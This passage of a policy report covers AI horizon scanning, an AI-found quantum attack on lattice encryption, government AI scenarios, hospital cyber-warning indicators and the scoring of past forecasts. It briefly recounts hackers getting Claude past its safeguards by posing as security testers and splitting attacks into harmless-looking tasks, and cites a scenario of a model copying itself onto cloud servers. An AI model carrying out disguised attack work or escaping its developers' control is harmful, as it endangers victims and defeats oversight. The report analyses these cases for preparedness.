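Here c is a constant for a given number of blocks. Mathematicians call such growth quasi-polynomial, and for large n it is much slower than the exponential growth of the older attacks. But an attack with slower growth can still take an enormous number of operations when n is small. In this invented example, the older attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes n^(16 × log₂ n).

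| Block size, n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack needs less computation only in the last row, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256. The real figures are similarly far apart. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. The older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach.

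Stronger versions of the standards keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks, and the resources needed for the new attack grow exponentially with the number of blocks.

Even a leading expert could not judge the danger without this detail. Before the paper came out, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the structured problems could "no longer be considered quantumly hard". He was working largely from the paper's title, which an outsider had recovered from a coded post with the help of AI models. After reading the paper, Aaronson added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He now thought the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone could reduce the computation needed to handle more blocks.

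### How officials and cryptographers responded

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though perhaps not enough to threaten the standards. It therefore advises organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, combine methods based on different mathematics, and design systems that let them replace a method quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more varied alternatives. NIST has already picked a backup called HQC that doesn't use lattices, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

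On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to post-quantum encryption, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Two days earlier, Ryan had advised people already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed change would be a bigger risk than the attack. This is compatible with NIST's advice, which was mainly for organisations that still rely on the older methods.

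In a separate warning on 2 December, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's accompanying guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) attributes the warning to unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic, distinct from the lattice papers. Outsiders could therefore examine the result that needs a future quantum computer, but not the findings that worried officials about encryption in use today.

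### Had earlier scans listed it?

Horizon scanners had listed the combination of AI and quantum technologies, but only in very general terms. Dwyer and Brough's experts named this pair more often than any other in early 2025, and the World Economic Forum included both among its eight domains.

"AI with quantum technologies" could mean running AI on a quantum computer, using AI to build a better quantum computer, or using AI to find new quantum algorithms. A horizon scanner interested in the first two would watch quantum hardware laboratories. Only a scanner interested in the third would have reason to ask cryptographers which of their assumptions an AI model might overturn.

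In July 2026, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), warned that AI combined with future quantum computers could break Bitcoin's cryptography. The warning was specific, but it was a response to a result that Anthropic had already published.

Specialists had more precise clues. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) presented an algorithm for a related problem whose running time grows in the same way. The cr.yp.to blog (June 2026) argued that ML-KEM's specification gave attackers more targets than the scheme's structure alone.

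Then AI models began to find weaknesses in other systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), the HAWK team withdrew the scheme.

In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) showed that researchers outside the AI companies could do similar work. The study's AI agents generated large numbers of possible attacks, and exact tests eliminated nearly all of them. Eight published constructions still failed, several of them based on lattices. In each case the fault lay in how the designers had used a hard problem, not in the problem itself. The November result was more serious because it attacked the underlying problem.

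By September, a scanner who had put these clues together could reasonably have predicted that AI would find a better attack on structured lattices. This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the clues were scattered among many other cryptography papers and a general scanning team would have needed a specialist to recognise them.

### When theory moves faster than hardware

AI can speed up work on another field's hardware, its theory or both. It might help engineers design quantum chips or correct their errors, but somebody would still have to build and test the machine. Claude didn't need a quantum computer to find the lattice algorithm, and neither would a mathematician. The bottleneck method would have correctly identified hardware as an obstacle to using a new quantum attack, but someone using the method could easily have assumed that hardware was also an obstacle to discovering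 one.

A better algorithm can also make a future quantum computer more dangerous without any change in its hardware. An attack that takes 10¹² operations would run for about 11 and a half days on a quantum computer that performs a million operations a second. If an AI model cut the number of operations to a hundredth, the same machine would finish in under three hours. An official who tracked only the size and speed of quantum computers would have no warning of this.

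| | General-purpose robots | Neural implants | Lattice algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Probably years between a good demonstration and wide use | Probably a decade or more before healthy people commonly use them | Two weeks for those who received the drafts, or four months from the HAWK result |
| Physical bottlenecks | Movement data, touch sensors, safety and cost | Surgery, clinical trials and few users | None for the discovery, but an attack needs a huge quantum computer |
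| Who could see the signal | Anyone following demonstrations and orders | Doctors, regulators and people who read trial records | Anthropic's staff, then invited cryptographers and the US government |

Governments have time to respond to the lattice algorithm because it requires a quantum computer. They might not have that time if an AI model found an attack that ran on ordinary computers, because someone could use it immediately. How much warning the government had would then depend almost entirely on when the company told it about the attack.

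For discoveries of this kind, scanners could learn from a company's failures as well as its successes. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. If a strong model worked on unstructured lattices for months and found nothing, that would be useful evidence that they are secure, whereas a lack of reports might only mean that nobody had looked. For structured lattices, the figure to track is the computing resources needed for the best attack on blocks of 256, which cryptographers can recalculate whenever someone publishes an improvement.

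## Turning warnings into plans

Organisations were already moving to new encryption when the lattice results came out, which helped NIST. Most warnings about AI arrive with no such plan in place. If a health minister learns from a scan that criminals may soon have a model that can break into hospital networks, officials still have to decide what to prepare for, when to start and who should do the work. GO-Science has written two sets of AI scenarios to help officials decide what to prepare for.

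### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its first set of AI scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team consulted more than 70 experts, listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both highly important and hard to predict. It then defined two extremes for each one that the world might plausibly reach by 2030.

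| Critical uncertainty | Low extreme | High extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI answers requests under human supervision | AI acts without human input and improves itself |
| Access | Big technology companies control most models | Many start-ups and open-source developers compete |
| Safety | Safety measures lag behind new models | Safety measures keep up |
| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life | AI is part of many daily activities |
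| Global cooperation | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations. To reduce the number, the team used morphological analysis, which compares outcomes from different uncertainties in pairs and rejects pairs that don't make sense together. The ten outcomes form 40 such pairs, and rejecting one pair removes every combination that contains it.

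The method chapter doesn't list the combinations that dropped out, but the experts' comments suggest why some might have. They thought people and businesses were unlikely to trust unsafe systems, so low safety fits badly with high use. Rejecting that pair would remove eight combinations, because capability, access and cooperation can each take either of two values (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). One of the eight is a world in which big companies control highly capable but unsafe AI, everyone uses it, and countries hardly cooperate. The experts also thought cooperation would be difficult if access was uncontrolled. Rejecting open access with high cooperation would remove six more combinations, since two of the eight with that pair are already gone, and leave 18.

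GO-Science's own checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose the final five. The aim was a diverse and interesting set, not the most likely futures. GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies, and it avoided scenarios that were mostly pleasant.

The example also shows that a consistency check can go wrong when two outcomes look incompatible only because nobody has yet thought of a reason why people would put up with both. None of the five scenarios from 2023 combined low safety with high use, but the 2026 set includes almost exactly the world described above, under the name Take-Off. In that scenario, people use unsafe AI because companies and governments are afraid of falling behind.

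### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published its new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. It has six critical uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from the general level of AI use to allow for a future in which nearly every firm uses AI but few people lose their jobs. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5. The scenarios follow three capability paths, in which progress slows (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) or accelerates sharply (Take-Off). GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

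This table gives the 2023 score followed by the 2026 score, using the pairings in the report's Annex C. Some uncertainties also have new names.

| 2026 scenario (closest 2023 scenario) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (AI Disappoints) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier (AI "Wild West") | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 | 2 → 2 |
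| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (AI Disrupts the Workforce) | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 4 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off (Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge) | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 5 | 2 → 1 |

The biggest change is in Take-Off, where the security score fell from 4 to 1. GO-Science merged this scenario with another from 2023, Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which capable open-source models caused accidents and misuse. Augmented Growth filled the vacant place, adding a more hopeful future to the set. It scores 5 for cooperation, while no 2023 scenario scored above 3. The adoption score rose from 3 to 5 in Transformation Economy because AI can hardly replace large numbers of workers unless most firms use it.

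The scores should be read with care. Annex C gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario gives it a 3. The scales have also changed, and a capability score of 1 on the new scale still means much better AI than existed in 2026. Open Frontier's capability score, for example, fell from 3 to 1 because the scenario now represents a slowdown, but its AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

### The cost of publishing late

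The 2023 scenarios are dated January 2024, but GO-Science didn't publish them until April 2025. That 15-month delay took up about a fifth of the time between January 2024 and the start of 2030. At the seven-month doubling time GO-Science cites, the length of tasks AI can complete would have more than quadrupled during the delay. The planning template had columns headed "Now", "Next year", "2025", "2027" and "2030", so by the time it was published, "Next year" meant 2026 but still came before the 2025 column.

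The delay made the content more outdated than the framework. GO-Science kept the five uncertainties in 2026 with small changes, but rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them. In the low extreme for capability, AI in 2030 was still limited to answering requests under supervision. By 2026, developers were selling agents that carried out long tasks with little supervision, which made this extreme out of date four years early. Half of the original 32 combinations included it.

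Officials from many departments helped with the scenarios in 2023, so the government may have benefited from them before publication. Businesses and local councils, which GO-Science also hoped would use them, had to wait. Even a rough version could have helped a council that signed a five-year software contract in 2024.

The 2026 scenarios may soon be out of date too. In Slow Burn, AI still struggles to produce new insights in 2030. Five months after the scenarios were published, Anthropic had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unreleased version of Claude. GO-Science could reply that the proof is consistent with Slow Burn, which allows AI to beat experts at work that software can check. Plans for a slowdown depend on the low end of each scale, though, so it would still be sensible to set a date for reviewing it.

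### How the health department used them

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) adapted the scenarios for its own work, which GO-Science presents as a case study. DHSC took high AI capability as a baseline because it thought the important question for health and care was how Britain would use, govern and profit from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist.

DHSC then defined the other uncertainties in more practical terms. Access now meant whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale and whom it would depend on, while cooperation meant whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it. DHSC chose three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended each further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff, equity and the health and care systems. It also asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the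 AI industry whether the results were believable.

The baseline assumption let DHSC concentrate on decisions it could influence, but it also removed both scenarios in which progress slows. DHSC would never test a staffing plan that relies on capable AI against a future in which the AI falls short. Open Frontier is also the scenario in which criminals make the most use of cheap open-weight models, which matters to hospitals. DHSC could keep its three detailed scenarios and spend an afternoon on the two it left out.

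GO-Science suggests three exercises for using scenarios. The simplest is stress-testing, in which a team asks how a policy would perform in each scenario. For example, a health ministry might test a plan to train fewer administrators that assumes AI will write up home visits and arrange carers' rotas by 2030.

| Scenario | What happens to the plan | What the ministry could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI needs regular human help, so there are too few administrators | Keep a smaller training course open |
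| Open Frontier | AI is cheap, but cyberattacks often stop the system | Practise working without it |
| Augmented Growth | The plan works until the system fails and staff can't cope | Practise working without it |
| Transformation Economy | AI does the work, but two American companies dominate the market | Write contracts that make it easy to switch supplier |
| Take-Off | AI does the work, but nobody can be sure it is following instructions | Keep staff who can check and overrule it |

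Practising without the system helps in at least two quite different futures, so the ministry could start without deciding which is more likely.

In backcasting, a team starts with a future it wants and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. For example, the goal might be that by 2030 every care provider can change AI supplier within a month. Providers might then need to rehearse a switch in 2029. New contracts would have to require a common format for records by 2028, and the ministry would have to agree on that format in 2027. The ministry controls its own contracts, but it would have to persuade suppliers to accept the format.

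A shock exercise tests a plan against a sudden event, such as a failed policy, the end of a trend, or something nobody expected. The 2023 scenarios came with some ready-made shocks, including a security breach that lets anyone use a leading company's best models.

### Writing an early-warning indicator

A stress test can show which futures would make a plan fail, but officials also need to know when one of those futures is approaching. GO-Science tells departments to ask what they would have to measure and monitor, and leaves the answer to them. A useful indicator has a measure, a threshold, an owner and an agreed response.

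Many warnings lack a usable threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in someone's ability to make a biological weapon. The phrase identifies the right danger, but it doesn't include a number, so two officials could read the same test result and disagree about whether the uplift was meaningful. Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul wanted to define when the risks from frontier AI would become severe, but there is still no single accepted set of thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

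AI companies also set their own thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats these as a possible source of early warning, since Google DeepMind, for example, says it will share information with the authorities when a model reaches a critical level of capability. However, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model crosses one. A government that wants a dependable warning therefore needs a measure it can check itself.

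A warning needs to leave time to respond. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that the threshold for reporting a capability should be lower than the point where the risk becomes unacceptable. The invented indicator below sets such a threshold for cyberattacks on hospitals, using Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated company networks.

| | Prepare | Act |
|---|---|---|
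| Measure | Successful attacks on Zero Energy without human help, out of ten | The same |
| Threshold | Any model succeeds at least three times | An open-weight model succeeds at least once |
| Owner | The health service's head of cyber security | The same person |
| Response | List all hospital systems without current security updates within 30 days. Fix or isolate the most important within 90 days, and practise working without computers | Disconnect every listed system that is still unfixed within 24 hours, and staff an incident team day and night |

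Two OpenAI models had already crossed the "prepare" threshold when AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. If open-weight models still trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, one might cross the "act" threshold between April and July 2027. That would give the hospitals time to finish the 90-day work. If the ministry waited for an open-weight model before starting the work, criminals could already download the model when the work began.

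The thresholds differ because a mistake has different consequences in each case. A model that succeeds only 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only about a 1 per cent chance of three or more. Requiring three successes therefore stops a lucky run from setting off months of work. Once criminals can download the model and retry, a single success is enough to justify acting. Ten attempts would still produce no successes 60 per cent of the time, so AISI might want to pay for more.

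Zero Energy isn't a hospital, and real attackers may not behave like a model in a test. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends combining capability tests with evidence about attackers and the likely damage. The owner could also track how many attacks the NCSC reports and how many hospital systems still lack updates.

The owner's authority matters as much as the numbers. If a hospital can refuse to disconnect a system, the owner can only advise it to do so. Before the warning arrives, the ministry would have to decide what the owner can order, who pays, and at what point the indicator should be retired because every new model passes the test.

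### What a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues think official planning for AI starts in the wrong place. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact, and it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, including much of what people fear from advanced AI. They criticise GO-Science's scenarios, by contrast, for covering a wide range of possible worlds without specifying what the government would have to do in them.

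Their alternative is capability-based planning, which defence and emergency planners already use. ("Capability" here means what a government can do, not what a model can do.) Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners would ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, whom that agency should consult, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the model down. They can answer these questions without knowing when or whether such an event will happen.

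To apply the method, Mengesha and colleagues collected four kinds of scenarios: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the use of AI in biological attacks, and its use in cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no questions and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. For cyberattacks, they asked whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This gives up to eight scenarios of each kind and makes it harder to bias the selection by accident. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 involved terrorism, and the list of capabilities based on them also emphasized terrorism.

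The researchers described each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing a model or cutting off its computing power. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated each capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

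The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. So far the team has rated only 13 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. It presents the results as an illustration of the method.

All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the priority-setting rules the team tried. The main exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in just 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

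The criticism of GO-Science is a little harsh, because GO-Science left policy out on purpose and gave departments exercises for adding it. But the exercises are optional, and DHSC's case study describes how the department built its scenarios, not what it decided to do. The two approaches are also compatible, since every scenario in the researchers' collection could happen in at least two of GO-Science's five worlds, though most suit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The researchers' method has no rule for when a government should start paying for a capability it may never use, and an indicator like the one for hospitals could provide one.

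### Resilience or prediction

Some researchers would put much less effort into predicting what AI will do next. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were still ordinary technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast the technology improves. They want a broad range of defences, of which making AI systems do what people intend is only one. They call resilience the most neglected defence and think it should become central.

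Resilience helps protect against dangers nobody has predicted. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better protected against a flood, a faulty software update and a criminal using an AI model, and its managers can prepare for all three without knowing how fast AI time horizons are doubling.

But no government can afford to prepare for everything. Mengesha and colleagues expect any broad set of scenarios to call for far more capabilities than a realistic budget could cover. To choose among them, they suggest asking whether a capability would be useful in many futures and whether it would protect cheaply against the worst ones. These two tests can favour different capabilities. Practising without computers would help a hospital in nearly any future. A legal power to make cloud companies shut down a runaway model would be useless in most futures, but might be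 the only thing that works in a few. To decide how much to spend on each, a minister needs some view of how plausible those few futures are.

Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to study how fast AI is improving and spreading and what holds it back, so they don't reject evidence about where AI is heading. The remaining disagreement is over how much a government should spend on watching AI and how much on making hospitals, banks and power stations harder to disrupt.

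Britain's pandemic planning supports both sides of the argument. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had correctly identified a pandemic as a leading danger. But its plans didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the virus, as happened with COVID-19, and according to Mengesha and colleagues this made the response ineffective. A later review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. Spare hospital beds and a large testing system would have helped against either disease, which supports the case for resilience, but only a government that took pandemics seriously would have paid for them.

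Plans also go out of date when nobody is responsible for renewing them. The American planning scenarios from the 2000s kept shaping the country's list of capabilities long after the main threats had changed. Foresight teams can disappear too, as the one behind *Global Trends* did in 2025. This is a good reason to make the health service's head of cyber security, rather than a foresight team, responsible for the hospital indicator. The health service will still need a head of cyber security after a reorganisation, although a new one may not know about the indicator unless it is in the job description.

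## How accurate past scans have been

Before spending money because of a warning, a minister can reasonably ask how often earlier warnings came true. Answering that requires each warning to have a clear claim, a date, a probability and an agreed way to decide what happened. If a forecaster gives a 15 per cent chance that 10,000 British homes will have a care robot by 2032, people could still argue about the result unless they agreed beforehand whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts.

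The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

Brier score = mean of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's squared error is 0.15², or about 0.02, if the care robots don't arrive, and 0.85², or about 0.72, if they do. The Brier score is the average of these squared errors over all the forecaster's claims. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst, and someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything gets 0.25.

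Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²). Saying 0 per cent to sound confident would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50 per cent to be safe would worsen it to 0.25.

A good (low) Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* therefore adjusts scores for difficulty before comparing forecasters who answered different questions.

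Nobody can score a scenario this way, because it comes without a probability. Readers can see that a scenario has become outdated, as GO-Science's 2023 set has, but they can't measure the error. Lists of issues have a similar problem, because an entry such as "large language models" is a topic, not a prediction that could come true by a certain date.

### The 2023 assessment, claim by claim

The UK government has published at least one scan of generative AI that can be scored, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023. It draws on research, intelligence assessments and expert advice. Officials attached phrases from the probability yardstick to many of their claims.

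The officials were less careful about the deadline. "By 2025" and "to 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year, and in one place they wrote "over the next 18 months", which would mean April 2025. The table below takes the end of 2025 as the deadline and uses the midpoint of each range on the yardstick.

| Claim | Phrase | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (25–35%) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
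| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain (95–100%) | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| Open models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (10–20%) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | Unlikely (25–35%) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Generative AI speeds up a converging technology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.3025 |

The errors add up to 0.5056, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of about 0.10.

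The first three outcomes are fairly certain. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2 to about 41 per cent. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, it rose from 35 to 82 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. AISI's estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks don't suggest a slowdown either.

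Commercial developers rarely publish the size of their models, so the best evidence on whether models have grown comes from open ones. Meta's biggest Llama model had 70 billion parameters in July 2023 and 405 billion a year later.

Open models improved a great deal but did not take the lead. They trailed by at least six months on hacking for most of 2025, according to AISI's figures. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, but the State of AI Report (2026) counted this as a lead on one kind of task, not overall.

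Whether the claim about converging technologies came true is a matter of judgement. The officials wrote that generative AI might accelerate "some of" a group that included quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnology, so one or two successes would be enough to make it true. Protein design is the strongest candidate, because by the end of 2025 biologists were using generative models to propose new proteins that worked. But nobody knows how fast the field would have moved without these models. If the claim were false, the score would improve to 0.08, because the officials had given it a slightly less than even chance.

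The table leaves out a sixth claim, that increases in risk from these convergences "will likely be felt beyond 2025". At 65 per cent, this would add an error of 0.12 if true and 0.42 if false, but it is hard to tell which applies. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its own models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which looks like an increase in risk before the deadline. But no known mass-casualty attack had depended on generative AI, and in February 2026 Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* still described concerns about biological weapons as increasing and emerging. The answer depends on whether people "feel" a risk when a company changes a rating or only when somebody gets hurt. The claim also doesn't rule out some increase before the end of 2025.

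### Had AI automated hacking by 2025?

The hacking claim affects the Brier score more than any other claim. If it came true, its squared error is 0.49 instead of 0.09, and the Brier score is 0.18 instead of 0.10.

The best evidence for counting it as true is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. The hackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting through stolen data.

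People still chose the targets, approved the most important steps and decided what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human then reviewed the work for two to ten minutes before approving it. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Some security specialists doubted even the 80 to 90 per cent figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*.

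The government wrote "fully automate", so the claim was false at the end of 2025, although someone who cares more about the effect on victims than about a few minutes of human approval could reasonably count it as true. Under the 18-month deadline it was clearly false, because the campaign came five months too late.

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026, Google's threat intelligence team had not yet seen fully agentic attacks become common on a mass scale. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only three months later, in July, the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out without human direction.

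Then in November, Google announced what its analysts believed was the first attack run entirely by AI. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system compared widely used software before and after each security fix, identified the weakness the fix had removed, wrote an attack and launched it. The hackers' data suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. Sysdig and Google can't both have found the first such attack unless they define it differently, so even specialists seem to lack an agreed definition.

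In either case, full automation arrived within a year of the latest deadline. "Unlikely by 2025" was a good forecast, but a hospital that took it to mean "not for some time" would have been badly prepared. The officials could have avoided this misreading by giving probabilities for several dates, for example 30 per cent by the end of 2025, 55 per cent by the end of 2026 and 80 per cent by the end of 2028.

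### How much five claims can show

A Brier score from five claims depends heavily on luck. If the government's probabilities had been exactly right, about three in ten of its "unlikely" events would happen, and the expected score for these five claims would be 0.16. Chance would commonly move the score by about 0.08 in either direction. Both 0.10 and 0.18 are within that range, so either score could come from a government that judged the odds perfectly or from one that was somewhat overcautious or overconfident.

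The score depends more on whether hacking counts as true or false than on the choice of midpoints. With the most and least favourable numbers in each range, the score runs from 0.08 to 0.13 if hacking counts as false, and from 0.15 to 0.22 if it counts as true.

Another check is to compare the government's score with that of an official who knew very little. Such an official might have given a 90 per cent chance that models would keep getting larger, 10 per cent to each of the three events that would break with the situation in 2023, and 50 per cent to the claim about convergence. The official would have scored 0.06 if the hacking claim is judged false, which is better than the government, and 0.22 if it is judged true, which is worse. Whether the government's expertise helped therefore depends on the same disputed outcome.

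Measuring the government's average score to within about 0.05 either way would take roughly 50 independent claims of this kind. In practice it would take more, because claims about AI tend to come true or fail together when progress speeds up or slows down. Departments could reach that number by pooling their assessments. About three in ten of their past claims marked "unlikely" should have come true. If they found that only one in ten had, officials would know that they had used the word too cautiously.

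### The NCSC's two-year assessment

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, uses the same yardstick. Most of its judgements cover the following two years, a period that ended in January 2026. Four of them are clear enough to try scoring.

| Claim | Probability | Outcome on a loose reading | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of cyberattacks | 0.975 | 1 | 0.0006 |
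| AI's help with gaining access contributes to ransomware | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| Attackers achieve more advanced uses before 2025 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Sophisticated uses stay restricted to skilled, well-resourced groups | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |

This reading gives a Brier score of about 0.06, which looks excellent, but it counts the first claim as true for any increase, however small. If the NCSC meant a rise that defenders would notice in their figures, the evidence for the claim is much weaker. In November 2026, ten months after the deadline, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported later that month had begun only in September. If the first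 claim is counted as false, the score becomes 0.30, which is worse than answering "50 per cent" every time.

The ransomware claim was very unlikely to be wrong. The NCSC wrote in the same document that ransomware gangs were already using AI, so the claim would be correct if they simply continued.

The fourth claim seems to have been right partly for the wrong reason. The NCSC expected sophisticated attacks to require good training data, which few groups had. The campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 did come from a well-resourced state group, but Anthropic found that the hackers used a commercial model and relied overwhelmingly on openly available security tools, with little custom software except to connect them. Anyone who accepted the NCSC's reasoning would have watched for groups collecting stolen data to train their own models, and might have missed a group that opened Claude accounts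 instead.

In 2024 the NCSC judged that the threat would come from better versions of existing methods, and that broader view has lasted well. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, made much the same point in November 2026, when he said the danger was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". In 2024 the centre also stated its main assumption, that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and advised readers to keep it under review. This was good practice, because a reader who saw Claude Mythos Preview's results in April 2026 would have known which judgements to reconsider.

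The NCSC has since published a successor, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. These projections would be easier to score if the NCSC said now which figures it will use to decide whether attacks have increased.

### How well experts predict AI

Forecasting studies provide many more scored claims than government assessments do. The largest recent check comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* presents results for the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers could score by 2025.

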